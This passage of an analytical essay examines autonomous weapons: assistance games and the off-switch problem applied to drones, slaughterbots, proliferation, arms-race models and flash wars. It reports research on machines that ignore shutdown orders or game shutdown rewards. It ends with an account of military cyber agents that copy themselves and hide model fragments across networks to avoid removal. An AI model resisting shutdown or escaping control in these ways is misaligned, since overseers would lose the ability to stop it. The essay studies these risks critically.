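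A weapon could instead count only its owner's preferences. *Human Compatible* considers such a "loyal" machine, a robot called Robbie that attends only to its owner Harriet, and raises the problem that Harriet may care nothing for other people. A review on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*, faults Russell for insisting that we cannot allow machines like this. The reviewer has a point about weapons, because an army needs them to be loyal to some degree. But if a commander does not mind civilian deaths, a fully loyal weapon would learn this and act on it.

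International humanitarian law offers a middle option between the two. It generally lets an attacker disregard an enemy fighter's wish to live, but not a civilian's. The +10 and −100 in the example follow this pattern. But lawyers and commanders wrote those numbers down in advance, and the machine did not learn them by watching anyone. The law also binds a commander who would prefer to break it. A weapon built to follow the law is therefore closer to the standard model than to Russell's new one, and its designers face the same difficulty of writing the objective down correctly.

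Commanders on the same side can disagree too. Suppose a brigade commander values the destruction of a bridge at +10, while the corps commander, who hopes to cross it next week, values it at −30. A machine that averages their preferences gets −10 and leaves the bridge standing. If the brigade commander knows about the averaging, he can act as if he valued its destruction at +50, which raises the average to +10, and the machine destroys the bridge. Russell says that assistance games can include several people, but he lists how to weigh their interests, including the preferences of evil individuals, among the open problems. Armies have long settled such disagreements by rank, which works reasonably well except between allies or when the senior officer is out of contact. But a machine that obeys the highest-ranking order barely needs to model anyone's preferences.

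Learning what people want from their behaviour is also harder in war. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. An operator who approves a bad strike after five seconds under shellfire may be making the same kind of mistake, and a machine that treated the approval as the operator's true preference would learn to give less weight to civilian lives.

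The off-switch game leaves out the enemy. In the game, a stop signal is evidence that the machine's plan is bad, but an enemy who learns to fake the signal can use it to protect his tanks. If the operator is again perfect and stops only unlawful attacks, but the enemy fakes a stop in a share f of the lawful ones, obeying every stop is worth 9.5 × (1 − f). Once f passes about 0.53, this is less than the 4.5 from firing regardless. More than 90% of the stop signals then come from the enemy, so a machine that treats them as evidence will start to ignore them, including the genuine ones from its own operator.

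The natural remedy is authentication, a code that only the operator's transmitter can produce. If it works, f falls close to zero and the original result holds again. A weapon could also obey every authenticated stop command, whatever its software estimates. An enemy who stole the code could then stop the whole fleet. This is a serious military disadvantage, but the weapons would at least fail by not attacking.

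### When the machine has the wrong idea

Other objections to Russell's proposal are not specific to war. Before the off-switch paper appeared, Soares and colleagues argued that making a machine uncertain about its objective does not make it correctable. They imagined a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist if its programmers tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is what it should maximise.

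Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply that their robot treats the attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad for the human, so the programmers' horror would count. This is an improvement over a machine that is uncertain only about which drug to use. But it assumes that the programmers have given the robot starting probabilities that include something close to the truth, and have made it interpret the human's actions correctly.

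*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that ignores an order to shut down because of a programming error. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have entered a minus sign as a plus, which makes the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine then calculates that the risky action is good whatever the human wants, so it takes that action whatever the human says, even if ordered to shut down. The loss of 50 therefore happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the human can expect to gain in all the other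 cases combined.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown order, which guarantees the human a positive average of 0.9. But if the machine can find a path on which the button never comes into play, the faulty version takes it and the problem returns. Rewarding the machine for accepting a shutdown is no better. Soares and colleagues prove that too small a reward gives the machine reason to prevent the shutdown, and too large a reward gives it reason to provoke one. A weapon that scored 20 for a recall and 10 for a radar might threaten its own side's trenches to get itself recalled. A reward that leaves the machine exactly indifferent removes both incentives, but Carey finds that even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button can end that indifference.

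Carey concludes that a shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers have checked, not on all of the machine's beliefs and values being right. This approach suits drones rather well. A sign error in a weapon might make its software swap friend and foe, and no amount of learning from the operator would reliably fix that. A separate abort circuit would still stop the drone if the signal got through. In Carey's examples, the circuit fails only when the machine can plan a way around it, which a Molniya or a Harpy cannot do.

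*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of goals is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the method ranks these goals in strict order and does not require the machine to be uncertain about human preferences. Because no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one, no number of destroyed radars would justify ignoring an order to stop. For weapons, this looks more promising than having the machine work out each time, from its own estimates, whether to defer.

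A machine may also stop asking its operator once it becomes confident that it has learned enough. In the off-switch game, the advantage of asking shrinks to nothing as the robot's uncertainty disappears, and a robot that is certain of u defers only to a perfectly rational human. In the weapon example, with an operator who errs 10% of the time, asking beats firing only while the machine's probability of a lawful target is below about 0.989. A small overestimate can therefore make the machine fire when asking would be better. If the software estimates the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.95, it calculates an expected payoff of 8.9 from firing and 8.81 from asking, so it fires. The true expected payoff is 4.5 from firing and 8.05 from asking.

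The standard reply is that a machine with accurate beliefs stops asking only when the human's errors would make asking do more harm than good, as with the toddler. That is true, but the off switch is there for cases in which the machine is wrong. Russell himself attaches conditions to the machine's initial beliefs when he states the benefits of assistance games. Designers could keep the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. An army using such a machine would miss targets as a result, and might well reduce the added uncertainty.

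A machine can start out too sure of what a human wants for the human to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building a shape together from blocks. The robot is considering two shapes, and infers which one the human wants by assuming that the human acts as if building alone. The shape the human wants needs the next block at the side. The other needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially assigns the other shape a probability above two-thirds, the human cannot stop it from completing the wrong shape. If the human adds the block on top, the robot adds the one at the side, and vice versa.

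The remedy is for the robot to treat the human's move as a message. A person who knew that the robot favoured the wrong shape would pick the move that best distinguished the right shape from the wrong one, and a robot that expects this can read the move correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough for a class of games in which goals and actions can be matched unambiguously. A battlefield probably doesn't meet this condition, because an operator's pause might mean doubt about the target, a bad connection or an incoming shell.

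Assistance games have now been applied to problems larger than toy examples. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a system that gives effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This addresses much of the worry that assistance games are too hard to compute. It does less to address the worry about wrong assumptions, because nobody in a shared building project is trying to deceive the machine.

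### Why today's drones fail differently

Investigators have described nothing in the software of Russian drones that amounts to a model of the operator or a plan for avoiding recall. Such targeting software typically fails by mistaking one thing for another.

Part of Russell's argument applies to weapons. In a 2020 interview with Carnegie Council, he explained that engineers usually train image classifiers to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google saw the problem with this when its software labelled a person as a gorilla. With about 20,000 categories, there are some 400 million possible confusions, and nobody has written down how bad each would be. Russell wants classifiers that are uncertain about how bad each mistake is, and so refuse to label some images or ask a person which errors are worse. He said at the time that this technology did not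 exist.

In the weapon example, whether the drone should attack depends heavily on how errors are weighted. If all errors counted equally, it should attack whenever a lawful target was more likely than not. If attacking a lawful target scores +10 and attacking an unlawful one scores −100, it should attack without asking only when the probability that the target is lawful is above about 0.91. At a probability of 0.6, a drone trained to count all errors equally would attack and lose 34 points on average.

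Even a drone that correctly weighs how bad each outcome would be needs accurate probabilities, and an enemy will try to make them inaccurate. Drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn says in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that people in a battle deliberately camouflage what they are doing. A drone that was right 95% of the time in tests may do much worse against soldiers who have studied it. Kallenborn also worries about drones that share information, because one drone's mistake could spread to 10,000 others. If 10,000 drones each err independently 5% of the time, about 500 attack the wrong target. If they all rely on one drone's identification, the average number of errors is the same, but 5% of the time all 10,000 attack the wrong target.

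It can be hard to tell from outside whether a weapon made a mistake. Russell said in the same conversation that Azerbaijan had used a version of the Harpy that blew up a school bus. Some claimed that the bus was carrying soldiers, and he acknowledged that the reason for the strike was still in dispute. The strike may have been a software error, a human error, or intentional.

Russell's main worry about these weapons is what people intend to do with them. He told Carnegie Council that he would like to keep them "as a separate concern" from the control problem, because the danger is that people will make vast numbers of them and use them to kill, not that the weapons will be too clever. He said people want a weapon to do only what they tell it. *If We Succeed* makes the same division, listing autonomous weapons with cybercrime and surveillance as problems of present-day AI and discussing the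 control problem under general-purpose AI.

An assistance game does not prevent this kind of misuse. A weapon that defers perfectly to its operator will carry out a massacre if the operator wants one. A weapon that gave weight to everyone's preferences would not carry it out, but the people planning the massacre would not install that software. Russell concedes that a "Dr. Evil" might remove any AI system's safeguards. He is not optimistic about preventing this, because the world has done badly at stopping malicious software. He therefore proposes a treaty to deal with autonomous weapons.

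He does see one connection between the two problems. A capable enough AI system with objectives of its own but no body could take over large fleets of autonomous weapons and use them to act in the physical world. The drones could be as simple as a Molniya, since they would only have to accept the system's orders. Whether they did would depend on how well the army had protected the codes that drones use to identify their operator.

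## Could small autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction?

Russell wants a treaty mainly because of how many autonomous weapons a few people could launch at once. He makes the case in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An autonomous weapon does not need a person to supervise it.
2. A small group can therefore launch as many as it can afford.
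3. A weapon that carries no crew and only has to kill one person can be tiny, so factories could make it very cheaply.
4. Its software can pick out victims by description, such as age, sex or ethnic group.
5. Small antipersonnel weapons will therefore become cheap, selective and scalable weapons of mass destruction, and states would be safer if nobody made them.

"Scalable" is a computing term. Google, for example, can answer twice as many searches by buying twice as many computers, without hiring twice as many people. Autonomous drones might scale in the same way, with one person able to use a thousand of them, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them.

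Russell imagines a shipping container holding a million quadcopters, each smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carrying three grams of explosive, though he calls this scenario speculative. The explosive is the best-supported part. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. A forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres and 27 tonnes, so a million drones would fit only if each weighed no more than about 27 grams and took up a space about 4 centimetres across. Quadcopters that light exist, but they usually fly for only a few minutes, so the container would have to be close to the victims.

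### Why Russell thinks accuracy is the wrong question

American and British diplomats have argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. Russell thinks this assumes that armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but armies attack four times as often, twice as many civilians die. Greater accuracy also helps someone who wants to kill civilians.

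An attacker who can send several weapons at one target doesn't need each one to be very accurate. Russell notes that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, but an army can accept a weapon that works 80% of the time because it can send three instead of one. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.8%.

Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway the governments that matter, so he appealed to their self-interest by comparing these drones with biological weapons. In 1966, American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon came to believe they would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969. Britain then helped start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention.

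The comparison is weaker in one respect, because armies have less reason to give up drones than chemical or biological weapons. Kallenborn pointed out in his conversation with Russell for the Future of Life Institute that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they could not control them. The wind might blow the agent back at their own troops, a drawback drones don't have.

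Drones look easier for terrorist groups to acquire than biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had perhaps a billion dollars and tried to make botulinum toxin, which kills in tiny doses. It apparently failed, since one member fell into a vat of what the cult thought was the toxin and was unharmed. Russell replied that such groups struggle to get biological weapons because no company sells them, whereas companies already sell autonomous weapons.

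### The letter, the film and the dispute with Scharre

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which AI researchers published in July 2015, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare or costly raw materials. According to Russell, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed the letter.

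The press kept illustrating autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, so Stuart Russell and the non-profit Future of Life Institute made a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In it, the head of an arms company shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a charge into the head. He boasts that $25 million worth could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and students. Russell showed the film to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017. The Russian ambassador angrily called it science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

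Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published a rebuttal the following month. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film good propaganda and a bad argument for a ban. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is his research institute in Washington.) Scharre accepted that the technology existed. But the story also needs four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as calling questionable at best:

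- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments will fail to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre mainly emphasised defences. Soldiers can jam small drones, shoot them, catch them in nets or burn out their electronics with microwaves, and he thought chicken wire might stop the ones in the film. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. He also argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building their own crude versions.

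Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes much of their reply. They pointed out that an American company was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small antipersonnel drone with a launcher that holds several at once. It still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon was working on drones that could operate with little contact. On defences, they cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They said that Britain had every reason to find countermeasures, but that after nine months these were at most 1.5% effective. They also noted that Islamic State, with an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions of such drones on a black market.

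They also called scalability "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy", which goes too far. Autonomy removes the need for a pilot for each drone, but people still have to make the drones, charge them, and get them within range and past the defences. Scharre was writing about these limits, and we can't determine by logic how tight they are.

### Which swarms would count

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn argued that some small autonomous weapons belong in the same legal category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He meant armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, whose drones move by themselves, choose their own targets and work together. A Phalanx gun does not qualify because it can't move itself to a target. The 2,018 drones that Intel flew together in 2018 don't qualify either, because they were unarmed.

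Kallenborn classifies drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction because a swarm can grow until it passes any casualty threshold and cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The label would have legal effects, because treaties already forbid weapons of mass destruction on the seabed and in outer space. But he doesn't want every swarm treated alike. He writes that ten thousand drones sent against a civilian population might justify military intervention by other states, while two drones sent against a military base probably should not.

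Russell's scenario doesn't fit Kallenborn's definition of a swarm well, because a million drones that each hunt alone do not work together, though they could kill just as many people. The two also seem to disagree about selectivity, since Russell fears weapons that pick out an ethnic group and Kallenborn fears weapons that can't distinguish fighters from civilians. Both fears can be justified, because software might recognise adult men quite well and still be unable to identify which of them are fighters. As recognition improves, though, Kallenborn's case will depend increasingly on scale alone.

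### Millions of drones, still with pilots

Ukraine has shown how quickly a country can mass-produce cheap armed drones. It made about 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Most that reach its army are small piloted attack drones. Grenada Chronicle reported that early in 2025 the defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million of these for just over $2.6 billion, or about $580 each. At that price, the $25 million in the film would buy about 43,000 drones, and Islamic State's 2015 budget would buy more than 3 million.

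Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the technology for a prototype existed and that the barrier was mass production. Drones that can kill a person are now mass-produced, although most are far bigger than a tin of shoe polish. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council credits these small drones with more than 60% of Russian losses in 2025. But a pilot still usually chooses the target, so Ukraine can attack with only as many drones at once as it has pilots. Reliable target-finding software would remove this limit, and the software recovered at Zaporizhzhia is a step towards it.

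The largest single attacks have involved bigger, long-range drones. Russia launched 1,567 of them and 56 missiles at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026, killing 24 people in Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). A missile may have caused some or all of those deaths, since NDTV's *Russia Fired Record 8,150 Drones At Ukraine In May* mentions one that hit a residential building in a barrage that killed two dozen. Ukraine's attacks are now about as large. Russia said it shot down 1,441 drones in one night in November 2026, and NDTV Profit's *1,441 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight Over Russian Regions, Russia Claims* (2026) reports several civilians dead.

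Single attacks with more than a thousand drones have killed dozens of people at most. This is useful evidence about defences, but it tells us little about Russell's scenario, because long-range drones mostly attack targets such as power stations and oil depots, and none of the drones in these attacks searched for individual people.

### How much defences help

Ukraine's air defences shot down 93% of the drones in the May attack and 91.7% of the 8,150 that Russia launched that month, according to *Almost 92% of drones were shot down by Ukrainian air defense*. These are the defence ministry's own figures, but even a much lower rate would make the Blitz a bad guide. Scharre was right that a growing threat would produce countermeasures, and some of them are drones. An adviser to the defence minister said interceptor drones brought down over 40% of the drones destroyed in a large attack on 24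 May, Channel 24's *Понад 8 000 ракет і дронів за місяць* reports.

If defences shoot down 92% of incoming drones, about 80 get through when an armed group launches 1,000, and 80,000 get through when a state launches a million. The figure of 80,000 assumes the defenders can shoot down the other 920,000, but Ukraine built only 100,000 interceptors in all of 2025. Good defences could therefore defeat a terrorist attack and still fail against a state with the factories that Ukraine and Russia now have.

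The 92% figure also comes from a country that has spent years preparing, and the drones it faces often fly for hours before they arrive. Drones released from a container inside a city would give far less warning. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that Ukraine said it had smuggled 117 drones into Russia months before using them against military targets on 1 June 2025. Most cities have no drone defences. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also expects slaughterbots, wants governments to start developing defences that police could keep in their cars, which rules out secret military technology.

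Defences help least when a government turns the weapons on its own citizens, because it controls the air defences and doesn't need to smuggle anything in. Scharre, who takes this danger seriously, said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020) that dictators have sometimes fallen because their security forces refused to fire on the public, as happened in Eastern Europe at the end of the Cold War. Soldiers don't always refuse, and Chinese troops did fire at Tiananmen. But a drone would never refuse, so autonomous weapons could remove one of the last checks on a dictator.

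### What armed groups have done

Recent evidence gives less support to Scharre's confidence that governments can keep such weapons from terrorists. ACLED (2025), which records political violence, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. It recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out fewer than ten armed drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

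These groups mostly did not need to steal military weapons. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar partly to commercial parts and freely shared know-how. This supports Russell's prediction that they would spread, but also Scharre's point that a ban on military production would not stop people from building their own.

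UN sanctions monitors found in August 2026 that neither JNIM nor two Islamic State affiliates in the region had attacked with drone swarms, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). JNIM mostly drops mortar shells and hand grenades from modified commercial quadcopters. AGC Communication News' *SAHEL. I droni IA del Jihad* reports that terrorist groups have used AI drones that find targets without an operator, but the attacks the monitors describe are much cruder.

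Drones can also kill thousands of people without operating in swarms. In Sudan, they killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, including fighters, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The Sudanese army gets drone technology from foreign states, and its rival, the RSF, gets it through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates.

### Banning only the small ones

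In late 2019 supporters and opponents of a ban met at Tegmark's house in Boston to look for a compromise. After failing to agree at first, they considered banning only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. This would let armies keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft but make small antipersonnel weapons illegal.

The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russell says an engineer in Russia had designed a bullet that exploded inside its victim, and Russian diplomats feared an arms race. They called a meeting at which states agreed to ban exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Artillery shells stayed legal, and Russell says the ban still roughly holds.

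Russell has mentioned a minimum payload of 5 or 20 kilograms for drones. Even if the drones themselves weighed nothing, a 27-tonne container could hold at most 5,400 with 5-kilogram payloads, compared with a million in his scenario. Each of these heavier drones could kill several people at once, but an attacker could no longer cheaply send one drone for each victim.

Russell considers this better than nothing but far from ideal. It would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller and cheaper weapons, and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical weapons ban even forbids armies from using irritants that many countries allow their police to use.

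Armies would also give up more under this compromise now than in 2019, because jamming is pushing them towards autonomy in the small drones it would forbid. Russia's V2U carries up to 3 kilograms and the Kargu-2 about 1.4, so a 5-kilogram minimum would ban both as autonomous weapons, while the Harpy, which carries about 23 kilograms, would stay legal. Armies would give up less under a ban that covered only weapons designed to attack people, but it would be easy to evade, because new software could turn a small drone that attacks vehicles into one that attacks people.

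## Does military competition make losing control of AI more likely?

Jamming has pushed Russia and Ukraine towards drones that can finish an attack on their own, and neither side can easily hold back while the other goes ahead. Some writers on strategy expect states to face the same pressure with far more capable AI. They worry that rival states will cut safety work to win a race, let automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene, and give AI systems weapons and protection that make them hard to stop. They also worry that a few people could use forces that need no soldiers to seize a state, leaving control with those few, at least at first, rather than with the public.

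No known war or coup has started in any of these ways, so the arguments rest on a mathematical model, a stock market crash and reasoning about what armies would do. These are decent reasons to think competition raises the risk, mainly by rushing people, but they are little help in estimating how large the risk is.

### A race in which caution loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

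A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

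s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

(If this comes out above 1, the team chooses total safety.)

The formula shows why more rivals increase the risk. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

With µ = 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole difference between the least and most capable team. The chances of disaster are then:

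| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk because the leader can see how close the next team is. At e = 1, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, or a rival that takes none would overtake it. With two teams, the gap between their random capabilities averages a third, so the leader's safety also averages a third and disaster follows 67% of the time. With five teams, the gap between the top two averages only a sixth.

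Adding rivals doesn't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut safety the most, but they are less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### Do armies really gain by cutting safety?

Commanders want weapons that obey them, so an army may not get ahead by neglecting safety. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader similarly argued that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. To include this in the model, suppose each precaution improves performance enough to offset half of what it takes off a team's score, so that the score is c − s/2. With two teams and e = 1, the risk of disaster then drops from 50% to zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 67% to 42% if everybody knows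 everyone's.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies this reasoning to countries. He argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk is part of competing.

This is a good objection for frequent failures. If a weapon disobeys one time in ten, a hundred trials will almost certainly reveal it. If it disobeys one time in 10,000, a hundred trials have only a 1% chance of revealing it, but an army that uses the weapon 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it disobey at least once. Wanting reliable weapons does little to remove failures that commanders have never seen. Armies also accept unreliable weapons when they are cheap, as Russell pointed out about weapons that work 80% of the time.

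Others object to the model of a race with a finish line and a single winner. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. (RAND is an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon.) Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at most tasks, to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, a state would lose much less by finishing second and could take more care.

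Mazarr adds that officials in neither country so far seem to expect a single decisive moment, but accepts that leaders who did expect one might act rashly. This seems the right way to treat the racing model, which describes what people do if they believe the winner takes everything, whether or not they are correct.

### When one side holds back

A common argument against restraint is that a careful country will lose to a careless one. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyze this case, but their assumptions are enough to work it out. Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. One of them publicly commits to total safety.

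| | Disaster | Careful team succeeds | Rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose s = 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One commits to s = 1, rival stays at 0.5 | 44% | 13% | 44% |
| One commits to s = 1, rival adjusts to 0.82 | 12% | 33% | 54% |

In the last row, the rival has raised its own safety out of self-interest, because it no longer has to cut safety so much to stay ahead and a disaster would deprive it of a victory it now expects. Even the careful team does better than before. But the rival also becomes much more likely to win, so the critics are right if the danger they mean is domination by the other side.

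One team's restraint can also make disaster more likely. If the rival takes almost no precautions (s = 0.1) and never changes, a team that moves from 0.5 to total safety raises the risk of disaster from 83% to 90%, because it makes the more dangerous team more likely to win the race. Whether restraint helps therefore depends on whether the rival believes the commitment and responds to it.

### Could a war start like the flash crash?

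On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion within minutes, and prices recovered in less than half an hour. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), regulators traced the "flash crash" to one very large order to sell futures, followed by automated selling from high-frequency algorithms. The falling price then scared buyers away, which made it fall further (Defense One, 2015).

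*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a "flash war" could start in a similar way if several countries automated their defences. Suppose a ship's automated gun misidentifies a passing drone as a missile and shoots it down. The other side's software automatically attacks the ship, and the ship's side automatically attacks the battery that hit it. All this could happen before an officer on either side understood the first report.

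The crash is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that later studies found that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) counts 18,520 smaller shocks in share prices between 2006 and 2011, many too fast for a person to respond to, yet describes the May 2010 crash as unprecedented. Most shocks evidently died out by themselves. This is reassuring about markets, but at a tense border even a shock that didn't escalate could kill people.

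A flash war would be harder to start than a flash crash. A program can sell a million shares without physically moving anything, while a drone has to fly to its target and a launcher runs out of missiles. More importantly, a flash war requires both sides to have let their machines strike back without human approval. A country could keep its automatic missile defences and still require a person to approve any attack on a launch site, which would break the loop of automatic retaliation.

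That safeguard depends on the person having time to think. People who take only seconds to approve whatever their software recommends can escalate a conflict almost as fast as machines. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war between the United States and China that ended in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

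A flash war would also be harder to stop. Regulators protect markets with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but Scharre pointed out in an article for CNAS (2018) that battlefields have nothing like them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania sees circuit breakers as a model for military AI. But an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, while an army can pause only its own weapons and may lose them if the enemy's keep fighting. A breaker that halted counter-attacks but left missile defences running would be easier for one side to adopt alone.

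Losses in war are also permanent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) contrasts the market's recovery with the damage from even one nuclear weapon. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of an American missile attack, judged that the system had malfunctioned, and did not alert his superiors. A machine with authority to respond would have held back only if a programmer had foreseen that particular malfunction.

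Automation could make nuclear crises more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green worry in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that fighting at machine speed would leave leaders less time to de-escalate. But they also think automation could make military communications and command systems more secure and resilient. A leader who trusts those systems to survive an attack has less reason to launch first.

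### Weapons made of software

An AI system that pursues objectives its operators never intended can do more harm if an army has already given it weapons. Military secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn from early failures. Armies build computers to keep working while an enemy tries to shut them down, which may also make these computers harder to shut down for safety.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry more about software that plans and carries out cyberattacks without a person than about physical or nuclear weapons. They compare a single rogue physical weapon to an industrial accident, because it will eventually run out of fuel or ammunition. They consider nuclear weapons a less likely route to disaster because nuclear-armed states have publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions.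 Cyberattack software needs no fuel, can copy itself and, in their view, would be dangerous long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to deploy such agents before testing them properly. One reason is that states can coerce a rival effectively by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. Another is that an agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate by itself if an attack destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. But a weapon should hold fire when it loses contact with its operator, and a dead hand is designed to do the opposite. A badly designed one might attack because a broken cable led it to register that the government had fallen.

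An escaped agent could be very hard to remove. It might spread copies of itself across many networks, or store its model in pieces on different computers, with duplicates of each piece. If defenders missed some of the pieces, the agent could rebuild itself from them. Dubber and Lazar think removing it completely might require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications.

The main practical obstacle to running a large model on stolen computers is that it needs a lot of computing power and runs slowly when its parts communicate over unreliable connections. Dubber and Lazar accept this but regard it as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. They cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that did over $14 billion of damage in 2017, as evidence that attacks can spread widely. They also cite thefts of hundreds of gigabytes from companies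 as evidence that large files can be moved unnoticed. Neither example shows that a large model could run for months on stolen computers without anyone noticing.

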